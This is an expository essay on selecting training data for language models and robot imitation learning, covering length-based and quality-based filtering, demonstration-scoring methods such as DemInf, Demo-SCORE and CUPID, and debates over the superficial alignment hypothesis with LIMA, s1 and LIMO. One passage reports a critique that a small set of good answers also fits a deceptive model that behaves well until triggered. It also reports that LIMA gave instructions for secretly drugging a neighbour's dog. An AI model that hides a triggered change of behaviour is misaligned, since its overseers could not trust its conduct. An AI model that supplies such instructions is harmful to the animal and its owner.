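Choosing examples by length is even cruder than choosing them at random. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the 1,000 examples in Alpaca with the longest answers. They compared it with a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had picked and edited by hand. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on long answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%. The model trained on long answers also beat one trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded highest.

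Model judges are known to favour long answers, so the researchers checked whether that bias explained the result. The long-answer model and LIMA wrote replies of similar length, so length can hardly explain the win over LIMA. In 425 comparisons with a model trained on all of Alpaca, people told to ignore length chose the long-answer model 71% of the time. The researchers suggest that long answers contain more to learn and are harder to memorise. In Alpaca, where most answers are short, a longer answer may simply be one that goes into some detail.

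### Good examples and useful ones

ChatGPT graded most of Zhao and colleagues' 1,000 long answers at only 3.5. *AlpaGasus* would have rejected those answers, yet training on the 1,000 produced a better model than training on its selection. So an example can be poor by the selector's standard and still be useful to the learner.

To call a reply good is to compare it with a standard. Its usefulness depends on what happens to a particular learner when the reply joins the training set:

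usefulness(z) = test loss without z − test loss with z

An example's usefulness depends on the learner, the other examples in the set and the test. A perfect reply that the model would have written anyway is almost useless, and so is the fortieth excellent reply about a dishonest colleague. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the strongest model's answers were probably as good as any in the pool, but they were less useful to a small model than answers closer to its own.

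*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of filtering web text for pretraining, tested whether human ratings identify useful text. Sixteen graduate students and professors working on AI judged whether each sample text belonged in a training set. One filter prompts a language model to judge each text. Given one text the raters had approved and one they had rejected, it ranked the approved one higher about 82% of the time. The model trained on that filter's choices scored about 28.5% on the project's main set of tests. Several simple word-based classifiers led to scores above 31%, and the ones with the highest and lowest scores in this group agreed with the raters equally often, about 73% of the time. Agreement with the raters was therefore no guide to which filter to use. This may be because the raters judged one text at a time, while a filter changes the whole mixture of training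 text.

The same gap between judged quality and usefulness appears with data made for answering questions. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, four model judges and six human experts ranked four versions of a text collection in the same order, but the higher-ranked versions did not help a system find the right passage more accurately. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) compared DEITA's quality score with the results of models trained on different datasets and found a correlation no stronger than 0.16 in finance and 0.04 in law, averaged over three models. In fields that require specialised knowledge or reasoning, the distance between a dataset and the task predicted the results better.

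The circularity objection concerns only whether the selector can recognise good replies. These results suggest that a selector who can do so perfectly may still choose a poor training set, much as an excellent doctor may be a bad judge of which cases to show students. They don't show that judging quality is unnecessary. Usefulness is always measured by some test, and a mathematics test needs an answer key that somebody got right. If a team instead tested how well its model imitated bad advice, bad replies would score as very useful.

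So each method in the table below leaves some judgement to people, although few of them ask for a verdict on every example.

| Method | What it keeps | What someone must judge beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Grading by a model (Chen and colleagues) | Answers graded 4.5 or higher | Which quality to grade, what grade is high enough, and whether the grader can recognise that quality |
| DEITA (Liu and colleagues) | Complex prompts with high-quality answers, without near-duplicates | What makes an answer better, and how much complexity and variety should count |
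| Instruction-following difficulty (Li and colleagues) | Examples whose prompt helps the learner least | Whether the answers in the pool are sound |
| Gradient similarity (*LESS*) | Examples that move the learner the way the target set does | Which examples belong in the target set |
| Embedding similarity (Ivison and colleagues) | Examples that resemble the target set | Which examples belong in the target set, and whether resemblance is enough |
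| Fit to the learner (Zhang and colleagues) | The answer the learner was likeliest to give | Which candidate answers are acceptable |
| Longest answers (Zhao and colleagues) | The 1,000 longest answers | Whether length goes with substance in this pool |
| Random draw | Any example, with equal chance | What goes into the pool |

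## How are demonstrations chosen for robots?

Anyone can see whether a robot has put a can in the right bin. Robotics researchers can therefore judge a set of demonstrations by training a robot on it and counting how often it succeeds. The choice of demonstrations matters because people usually record them by steering a robot arm remotely, and some people are much better at this than others.

In 2021, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues compared skilled and less skilled operators in a study that produced robomimic, a set of simulated tasks that researchers still use. In one task the arm moves a can from one bin to another, and in a harder one it fits a square nut over a peg. One proficient operator gave 200 demonstrations of each, and six people of mixed ability gave 300, which the researchers sorted into better, okay and worse. Belkhale and colleagues report how often policies trained on each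 group's demonstrations succeeded:

| Demonstrations | Can | Square nut |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient operator (200) | 96% | 58% |
| Better operators (100) | 56% | 36% |
| Okay operators (100) | 40% | 12% |
| Worse operators (100) | 22% | 2% |

The proficient operator's set is twice as large as the others, which may account for some of its lead. The other three sets are the same size, so size cannot explain the differences between them.

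### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale and colleagues explain such differences through compounding error, the tendency of an imitator's small mistakes to carry it into unfamiliar situations. They prove that

(gap between the learner's situations and the expert's) ≤ (1/T) × Σ (T − t) × (action mismatch at step t)

where T is the number of steps, t counts from zero, and the mismatch is the difference between the learner's and the expert's choices in the situations the learner reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same mismatch at the last.

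Collecting demonstrations with consistent actions is one way to keep the mismatch small. If one operator grips the nut by its handle and another by its edge, a simple policy may average the two movements and miss both the handle and the edge. The demonstrations also need to cover the situations that the learner's own errors lead to.

These aims can conflict, and Belkhale and colleagues separated them by using scripted demonstrators. In one set of recordings, random disturbances moved the robot, and the script chose the right action from wherever it ended up. In another, the script's own actions included enough randomness to take the robot through a similar range of situations. Disturbances generally improved the trained policy, until they spread the data too thinly. Policies trained on the random actions did only moderately worse when there were many demonstrations, because the errors averaged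 out, but much worse when there were few. An operator who recovers from a push therefore adds variety with little of the harm caused by accidental wandering.

Consistency is harder to measure than to define. Belkhale and colleagues measured it by comparing actions in similar situations, and the worse operators scored as slightly more consistent than the better ones on both tasks. Yet the researchers could see the worse operators grasping different parts of the nut.

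### Scores from the recordings alone

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, developed a score called DemInf that rewards both consistency and variety. It estimates the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A), the entropy of the actions, measures how varied they are overall, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain the action is once we know the situation. Mutual information is the difference between the two. Suppose a robot moves left half the time and right half the time. If the situation always determines the direction, H(A) is one bit and H(A | S) is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. If the robot chooses at random, both terms are one bit and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the robot always moves left, because both terms are zero.

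Robot datasets are too small for the usual methods of estimating this quantity, so DemInf works from neighbouring data points:

1. Train two networks to compress each situation, and each short run of actions, into a few numbers.
2. For each recorded pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting another pair as near only if both its situation and its action are near.
3. Count how many recorded situations lie within that distance (nₛ) and how many recorded actions do (nₐ). The pair's score is −ψ(nₛ + 1) − ψ(nₐ + 1), where ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm.
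4. Average the scores over each demonstration and discard the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

If operators did different things in similar situations, the search in step 2 has to go further to find k neighbours. The search then covers more situations and actions, which lowers the score.

Hejna and colleagues discard whole demonstrations rather than single steps because discarding the lowest-scoring steps would remove those around the grasp. These steps score low because the exact moment when the gripper closes is hard to predict, but a robot trained without them could not learn to pick anything up.

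On robomimic's can task, training on the demonstrations DemInf selected gave a success rate more than 10% higher than training on all of them. The researchers also collected demonstrations for two tasks on a physical arm, half of which contained deliberate mistakes. The half that DemInf selected gave better policies than a random half on both tasks, but for putting a pen in a cup, training on everything did slightly better still. Unlike any human judge, DemInf can also score a demonstration higher because it contains long pauses, since a robot that stands still is perfectly predictable.

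Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a much cheaper score for smoothness. They treat the gripper's path as a signal, split it into frequencies as one might split a sound, and compute

W = Σ |X(Ω)|², summed over all frequencies Ω and the three coordinates of the gripper's position

where X(Ω) gives the strength of frequency Ω. Jerky corrections add high frequencies, so they discard the demonstrations with the highest W. Scoring a dataset took about ten seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf. They then kept half of the demonstrations in eight comparisons, which covered the can and nut tasks, two sets of operators, and learners with or without cameras. The resulting policies succeeded 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for training on everything and 71% for DemInf. Keeping the half that people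 had labelled best gave 72%.

As written, the formula for W probably doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of |X(Ω)|² over all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. Shuffling the positions into a random order would therefore make the path much jerkier without changing W. W does grow with the length of the recording. In robomimic's nut task, the worse operators took about 350 steps and the better ones about 190, so filtering by W may mostly remove slow demonstrations.

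The score did help in a more realistic test. Five people at a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, taught a robot to open a microwave, each giving 15 to 20 demonstrations. Sojib and colleagues adapted a pretrained robot model to each person's demonstrations and let it try 20 times. It succeeded in 15% of attempts when trained on all the demonstrations, 27% with DemInf's selection and 38% with their own. Because there were only five teachers and their results varied widely, it is uncertain which of the two selection methods is better.

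### Watching the robot try

A demonstration can succeed and still be a bad one to copy. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that tries the same grip may drop it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe Demo-SCORE, a method for finding such demonstrations by letting the robot try to copy them:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
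2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. For each copy except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's position at any moment whether the attempt will succeed. Keep the classifier that predicts the last copy's results best.
4. Apply it to every moment of every demonstration, and keep a demonstration τ if its average predicted success is above a threshold γ:

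(1/T) Σ q(success | sₜ) > γ

Here q is the classifier's prediction, and γ is its average prediction over the attempts it was trained on. Testing the classifiers on a different copy's attempts keeps the method from choosing a classifier that has only memorised one policy's quirks. Without that check, success on a simulated peg task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

Training on all the demonstrations for that task gave 79.9%. The strongest rival method, which adds the robot's own successful attempts to the training set, reached 88.2%. On four tasks with physical robot arms, Demo-SCORE raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points, measured over 30 attempts each. In the task of picking a strawberry out of a cluttered breakfast platter, it mostly removed demonstrations that approached the fruit from above. The researchers think a human reviewer could easily have missed what was wrong with them.

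The method needs both successes and failures to learn from. It also looks for positions that correlate with failure, which may have nothing to do with what caused the failure.

### Tracing results back to demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tried to get closer to the cause by asking what would happen to the robot's success rate if one demonstration counted for slightly more in training. They estimate the answer without retraining, using influence functions, a technique that traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. For a demonstration ξ, the estimate is

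influence(ξ) = the average over attempts of (R/T) × Σ Σ c((s′, a′), (s, a))

R is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one. The sums run over every pair (s′, a′) in the attempt and every pair (s, a) in the demonstration. The term c measures how much the log-probability of the robot's action would rise if the demonstrated pair were given more weight. It comes from comparing gradients, as *LESS* does for text, with a correction for the curvature of the training loss. A demonstration therefore gains credit for making the actions in successful attempts more likely, and loses credit for making the actions in failed attempts more likely.

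Suppose the robot makes four attempts, of which two succeed and two fail. For one demonstration, the double sum divided by T is 0.2 in each success and 0.5 in each failure. The demonstration's influence is (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = −0.15, so it is a candidate for removal.

In the first of two tests on a physical arm, both using only successful demonstrations, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it in the rest. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 attempts. Demo-SCORE could not run because the policy had no successful attempts for it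 to learn from. DemInf did not help because the lifting demonstrations varied more, so it rated them lower.

In the second task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement appeared more often with one background colour in the demonstrations, so the robot partly learned to choose its movement by the colour. It succeeded 44% of the time when trained on all the demonstrations and 84% when trained on those CUPID selected.

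Human labels did not reliably identify the most useful demonstrations. On robomimic, the demonstrations DemInf selected had the highest average human rating, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. *DataComp-LM* similarly found that agreement with human raters did not identify the best text filter.

CUPID did worse when a rival group tested it. In the eight comparisons by Sojib and colleagues, it averaged 53%, below the 58% for no selection. The difference may come from the tasks, the settings or the number of attempts used to estimate influence. A group testing its own method also has less reason to tune a competitor's. CUPID's gains on a physical arm remain promising but unconfirmed until someone without a stake in the result repeats the comparison.

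Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, used about ten demonstrations that somebody had already judged successful in place of the robot's own attempts. They score each pair by

score(s, a) = the highest value of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a) over all pairs (s′, a′) in the ten demonstrations

where g is the gradient scaled to length one. They use the highest value because a movement that teaches grasping should resemble the grasp in a good demonstration, and averaging would also compare it with the reach and the release. They then average the scores over each demonstration and keep the best ones.

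When the method chose from 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of the can task, training on its selection gave 99.2% success, compared with 76.0% for the strongest rival method. For grasping a banana with a physical arm, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. Selection was easier here than in the recycling-bin test, because many recordings were outright failures and the researchers set the method to keep as many recordings as there were successes. Lee and colleagues also replaced the ten good demonstrations with the robot's own attempts at opening a cabinet, 5 successful and 15 failed, and the method still improved on training with everything.

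### Finding bad demonstrations and training good policies

Researchers often justify a score by showing that it can detect bad demonstrations. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every defective demonstration scores higher than every clean one.

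Three preprints that one researcher posted in June 2026 test whether detecting defective demonstrations well leads to good policies. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) used a simple simulator in which 40% of the demonstrations were defective. When the defect was opening the gripper too early and dropping the object, the best detector compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, and had an AUROC of 0.863. It also produced the best policy of any detector, which succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% without selection and 62.7% with only clean demonstrations. But the second-best detector, with an AUROC of 0.762, raised success only to 37.3%.

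The second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used the same defect in a more realistic simulator, with 16 clean demonstrations and 64 defective ones. For each score, Bedi removed the 20 demonstrations ranked lowest. Training on all 80 gave 3.3% success, and training on only the 16 clean ones gave 93.3%.

| Score | AUROC | Success of the policy |
|---|---|---|
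| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average clean demonstration | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Outlier detection | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Low variation in actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |

The best detector gave the second-worst policy, and a much weaker detector came close to the result for clean data. One likely cause is that AUROC covers every possible cut-off, while a selector uses only one. Suppose there are 4 clean and 16 defective demonstrations, and the selector drops the five with the lowest scores. One score ranks three clean demonstrations first and the fourth last. Its AUROC is 0.75, but the selector drops one of the four clean demonstrations. Another score ranks all four clean demonstrations together, below seven defective ones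 and above the other nine. Its AUROC is only 0.56, but the selector keeps every clean demonstration. Bedi reports something similar for selection by gripper timing, which kept defective demonstrations that released the object fairly late and discarded some clean ones.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Any selection of 60 from this set contains at least 44 defective demonstrations, so even a perfect detector would only have cut their share from 80% to 73%. The paper does not explain how so small a change could raise success from 3% to 90%, or why the last score in the table led to 77.8% success when it ranked defective demonstrations above clean ones more often than not.

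Chance probably played a large part. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and for some scores the runs differed enormously. In the third preprint, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), five runs with one score on one task gave success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100%. Their average was 58.0%, below the 64.0% for no selection. That paper also attributes the better results to scores that track the gripper, the kind that did so badly in the second audit. All three studies are small and simulated, with one main type of defect and a simple policy. They give good reason to test a selection method by the policy it produces, but repeating the experiment may well change the order of the scores in the table.

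The second audit also found that five scores had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, largely because they were sensitive to length. This result is more secure because it doesn't depend on training a policy. In the original recordings, the successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while the defective ones ran to the 500-step limit. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROC of outlier detection fell from 1.000 to 0.440. Three of the scores had also used demonstrations already known to be clean, so part of the judging was done before they ran.

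### Keeping enough data

Discarding weak demonstrations can leave too few. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but for the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. When Lee and colleagues kept fewer demonstrations, the loss of coverage affected success, and they recommend trying several subset sizes.

A team may be able to avoid the choice by training in two stages. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), Michaël Mathieu and colleagues trained agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded human games. Agents trained on all the games and then on those of top-tier players generalised better than agents trained on either set alone. This is probably because the full set includes positions that strong players seldom get into, while the second stage makes the agent's choices more like those of strong players.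 Chen and colleagues similarly recommend using Demo-SCORE in the final stage of training and not the first, because it may narrow the range of situations covered.

### Deciding what counts as success

People who have never steered a robot arm can tell whether a spoon is in its holder. By recording that result, they can pick out good demonstrations even if they couldn't give one or say what is wrong with a bad one. So the competence reading of the circularity objection, that choosing good examples takes the competence being taught, fails for tasks like this.

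Somebody still has to decide what result to record. In one of Hejna and colleagues' tests, a robot got one point for grasping any sweets, two for bringing them to the user and three for bringing exactly one. A robot that brought a handful therefore scored lower than one that brought a single sweet, though some users might prefer the handful. When Chen and colleagues' first policy never filled a cup with jellybeans, they gave credit for each of five stages, so taking a cup from the dispenser counted as much as filling it.

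The choice of demonstrations also depends on the test conditions. CUPID could select demonstrations of lifting the recycling bin because the robot's attempts took place after the weight had shifted. With the original bin, sliding would presumably have worked, and there would have been no basis for removing those demonstrations. Someone had to foresee that the bin might change, or notice when it did.

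The advice team could likewise find out whether the woman later reported her colleague, kept her job or stayed friends with him. It would then have to decide which of these outcomes made a reply successful.

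## How much can a small chosen set teach?

The advice team plans to train its model on a hundred replies, which seems far too few to teach moral judgement. The best-known reason to think a small set could be enough comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on exactly 1,000 prompts and their answers.

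Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and used a program to remove those that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They wanted the prompts to be varied and the answers to all sound like the same helpful assistant.

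Paid workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with answers from the leading chatbots of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude and 58% with Google's Bard. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca.

To find out what made the difference, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on various sets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also led to higher grades than equally good wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. But increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the grades. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and the large model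 failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After the researchers added only 30 conversations and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46.

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, here meaning the training that turns the model into an assistant, teaches it which of the many ways it can already write to use with users. Zhou and colleagues add that, if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

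### Doubts about the evidence

*MetaAI*, a critical post on the website GreaterWrong, points out that the 43% includes ties. The workers preferred LIMA's answer outright in 18% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 57%. The LIMA paper reports no standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness or conduct. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but the researchers did not try those prompts on the other chatbots, so it is hard to say whether 80% is good. *MetaAI* also calls the hypothesis vague, because Zhou and colleagues never define "sufficiently".

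Some readers thought the post too harsh, since human comparisons can be more informative than a badly designed benchmark and GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. That seems fair, but the test was less independent than it looks. One group of the paper's authors wrote 200 of the 1,000 training prompts, and a second group wrote 250 prompts for the test. The researchers removed 20 of those as problematic, and the other 230 made up most of the 300 test prompts. They acknowledge that contact between the two groups gave their prompts some shared assumptions.

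The post's theoretical objection is that any small set of good answers also fits a deceptive character who behaves well until something triggers a change. The same problem arises with Wittgenstein's pupil, who follows the teacher's examples of adding two up to 1,000 and then starts adding four. A reader replied that ruling out every bad answer was never part of the hypothesis.

Two of LIMA's replies, both in the form of helpful advice, show the problem for anyone training an adviser. A person who wanted to break up a colleague's relationship got the reply that doing so would be unethical. Another, who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, got the name of a medicine and instructions for giving it.

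### What tuning changes, word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned chat model answer 1,000 prompts. For each word of an answer, they gave the untuned version of the same model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the word the tuned model had chosen. It ranked that word first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The words it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words that begin a refusal or a warning. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

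Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and as few as three example answers before the user's question. They wrote each example to acknowledge the question, give some background, list detailed points and close with a summary and any warnings. They report that, on 1,000 instructions, strong untuned models prompted this way matched or surpassed versions that their developers had tuned.

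These percentages can understate the effect of tuning. In a 200-word answer, the untuned model would have chosen a different word about 45 times, even though it was given the tuned model's words up to each point. If the tuned model begins "However, before you report him", the untuned one may continue sensibly, but it might never have written "However", and a few such words of style can determine what advice the woman with the dishonest colleague receives.

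Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured performance with objective tests and found that it kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law. They also found that suitable training improved models' ability to use new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their result need not contradict LIMA's, because LIMA used ChatGPT to grade how helpful an answer seemed, and a model may need far fewer examples to learn to sound helpful than to become better at reasoning.

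### Measuring how much the examples add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the argument by defining its terms. Let θ be a pretrained model, T a task and δ a level of performance. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T at level δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches δ on T with access to θ

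The program may contain training examples, a prompt or changes to the model's parameters, so the definition allows LIMA's method and URIAL's to be compared on the same scale. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model, but would need a very long one otherwise.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, equivalent to about 545 characters of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

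Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore accept Raghavendra's finding, since a little information may be enough for good performance while the best performance may need much more. They disagree with *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts as superficial only what a model can gain from retraining its last layer. That paper concludes that such gains account for much of alignment but not the reasoning part. On GSM8K, retraining only the last layer required a long program and still gave poor accuracy, so it is a bad measure of how little information a model needs.

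The definition clarifies the dispute but does not settle it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how well it must perform, for adaptation to count as superficial. They also found that the smallest pretrained model reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' full post-training of that model, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the change, but it evidently did more than choose a format.

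### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups tested whether small sets could also bring out mathematical reasoning. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces, which are long records of a model trying approaches to a problem and checking its steps.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They selected 1,000 in four steps:

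1. Remove questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581, and accept 384 of these straight away because they came from datasets the researchers trusted.
2. Remove every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496.
3. Sort the remaining questions by field, such as geometry or biology.
4. Pick a field at random, then a question from it, favouring those with longer traces, until the set is full.

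Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The researchers compared the resulting model with models trained on other selections from the same pool. AIME 2024 and MATH500 test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
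| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the chosen set worked about as well as training on the whole pool, which took 56 times as much computing. The chosen set's lead over the random set is less certain. It scored 50.0% on AIME against the random set's 36.7%, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is four problems. Three papers that tested the same Qwen model before any further training reported AIME scores of 26.7%, 16.5% and 16.7%, so scores can differ by about three problems without any difference in training examples. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the chosen set led the random set by 2.4 points.

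Muennighoff and colleagues can also make the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it is about to stop. This step raised the AIME score to 56.7% and required no examples.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817. They dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often, and balanced the rest across topics. For each problem, they collected solutions from people and models, discarded those with wrong answers, and read the rest together to work out what the good ones had in common. They decided that good solutions devote more words to the hard steps, introduce ideas gradually and include very frequent checks of their results. They then used rules and a language model to apply these criteria.

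The trained model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and averaged 72.8% over ten tests, some of them in Chinese, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. Before training, the model averaged 49.9%. Training it instead on 114,000 traces from DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model of the time, raised the average to 58.3%, while training it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the average to 32.3%. Those solutions also differed in kind from the chosen examples, so the last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

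Ye and colleagues also varied one ingredient at a time. They sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades, and training on the best grade gave AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst. Replacing easy problems with hard ones raised scores by about 16 points. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Qwen1.5 has the same design and size as Qwen2.5 but was pretrained on poorer mathematical text. Trained on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, 47 points below Qwen2.5.

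They conclude that a small set can bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the examples show how to use it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a later version of their procedure ranks solutions to 2,125 problems and keeps the top 800. It also notes that the smallest training sets work best with larger models.

### Whether less is really more

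Later work supports a more modest claim. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve reasoning substantially, and that adding more can do harm. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), for example, doubling a training set with examples of mixed quality lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.92%, while adding 0.4% more examples, all of high quality, improved it.

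A small chosen set can improve a model, but larger sets can improve it further. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), performance on a range of reasoning tasks was still rising at 500,000 examples, and it rose faster with sets built outwards from the s1 and LIMO questions than with random ones. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared choosing examples with adding more of them on hard problems. A model trained on about 1,000 examples chosen for their similarity to the test questions scored 33.6%, and one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 28.4%. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples gained 7 points, more than the 5 from choosing, even though the selectors had seen the test.

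A carefully chosen small set can teach about as much as a somewhat larger one. The striking results of 2023 and 2025 depend mostly on how much the model could already do.

### Learning from wrong answers

A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in Muennighoff and colleagues' dataset to be correct. The researchers deliberately allowed incorrect solutions because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning.

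In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model both on 4,618 traces with correct answers and on altered versions of that set, and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct answers | 66.3% |
| Only wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
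| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |

Training on traces that all ended in the wrong answer still produced two thirds of the improvement. Shuffling the steps of correct traces removed the whole improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns the structure of the reasoning, such as when to check a step or abandon an approach, and that the content of each step matters little.

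The conclusion is a bit too strong. A trace can reach a wrong answer through one mistake among fifty sound steps, so the "wrong" set probably contained a lot of correct mathematics. The corrupted digits are better evidence because they put nonsense such as "1 + 1 = 3" into the steps themselves. But when every digit was corrupted, the model could no longer do mathematics at all. Errors seem to have done little harm as long as enough of the content agreed with what the model had already learned.

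### What pointing requires

If a model already has most of the competence from pretraining, the examples draw it out instead of supplying it, much as Socrates believed that his questions only reminded the boy of geometry he already knew. This weakens two premises of the circularity objection. Premise 1 is that the selected examples must be mostly good. In mathematics, models learned a good deal from examples with wrong answers, though one could reply that these were good examples of method. Premise 4 is that judging the examples takes the competence the learner is meant to gain. Muennighoff and colleagues did not have to solve their 1,000 problems. Their program needed only the fact that two models had failed, the field of each problem and the length of the trace.

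This kind of selection is less suited to advice. A mathematics trace that includes careful checking can teach a model to check, and the model can then use the arithmetic it already knows to correct the errors. The equivalent in advice would be a reply that considers the sick child, the employer and the woman's own position but still recommends the wrong thing. Such a reply might teach a model to consider everyone affected, but none of these experiments tested that, and the model would still need good judgement of its own about what to recommend.

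The examples also have to distinguish the behaviour the team wants from similar behaviour. A pretrained model can write like a wise counsellor or a glib columnist, because its training data includes both. If the team's hundred replies are warm, orderly and about easy cases, either writer could have written them. The team has to include replies that the columnist would not have written, such as one that tells the woman something she does not want to hear, and it has to be able to recognise them.

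Models can follow the wrong feature of an example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose prompt contained a worked problem about the digits 1 to 8, followed by a different problem about the same digits. The model copied the method from the first problem, splitting the digits into two groups with sums near 18, but this method did not solve the second problem.

A chosen set can contain little information even when choosing it took a lot of work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which required training data and a way of scoring answers. Likewise, a record of which drafts the advice team kept is very short, but the team had to read and judge all the drafts to write it.

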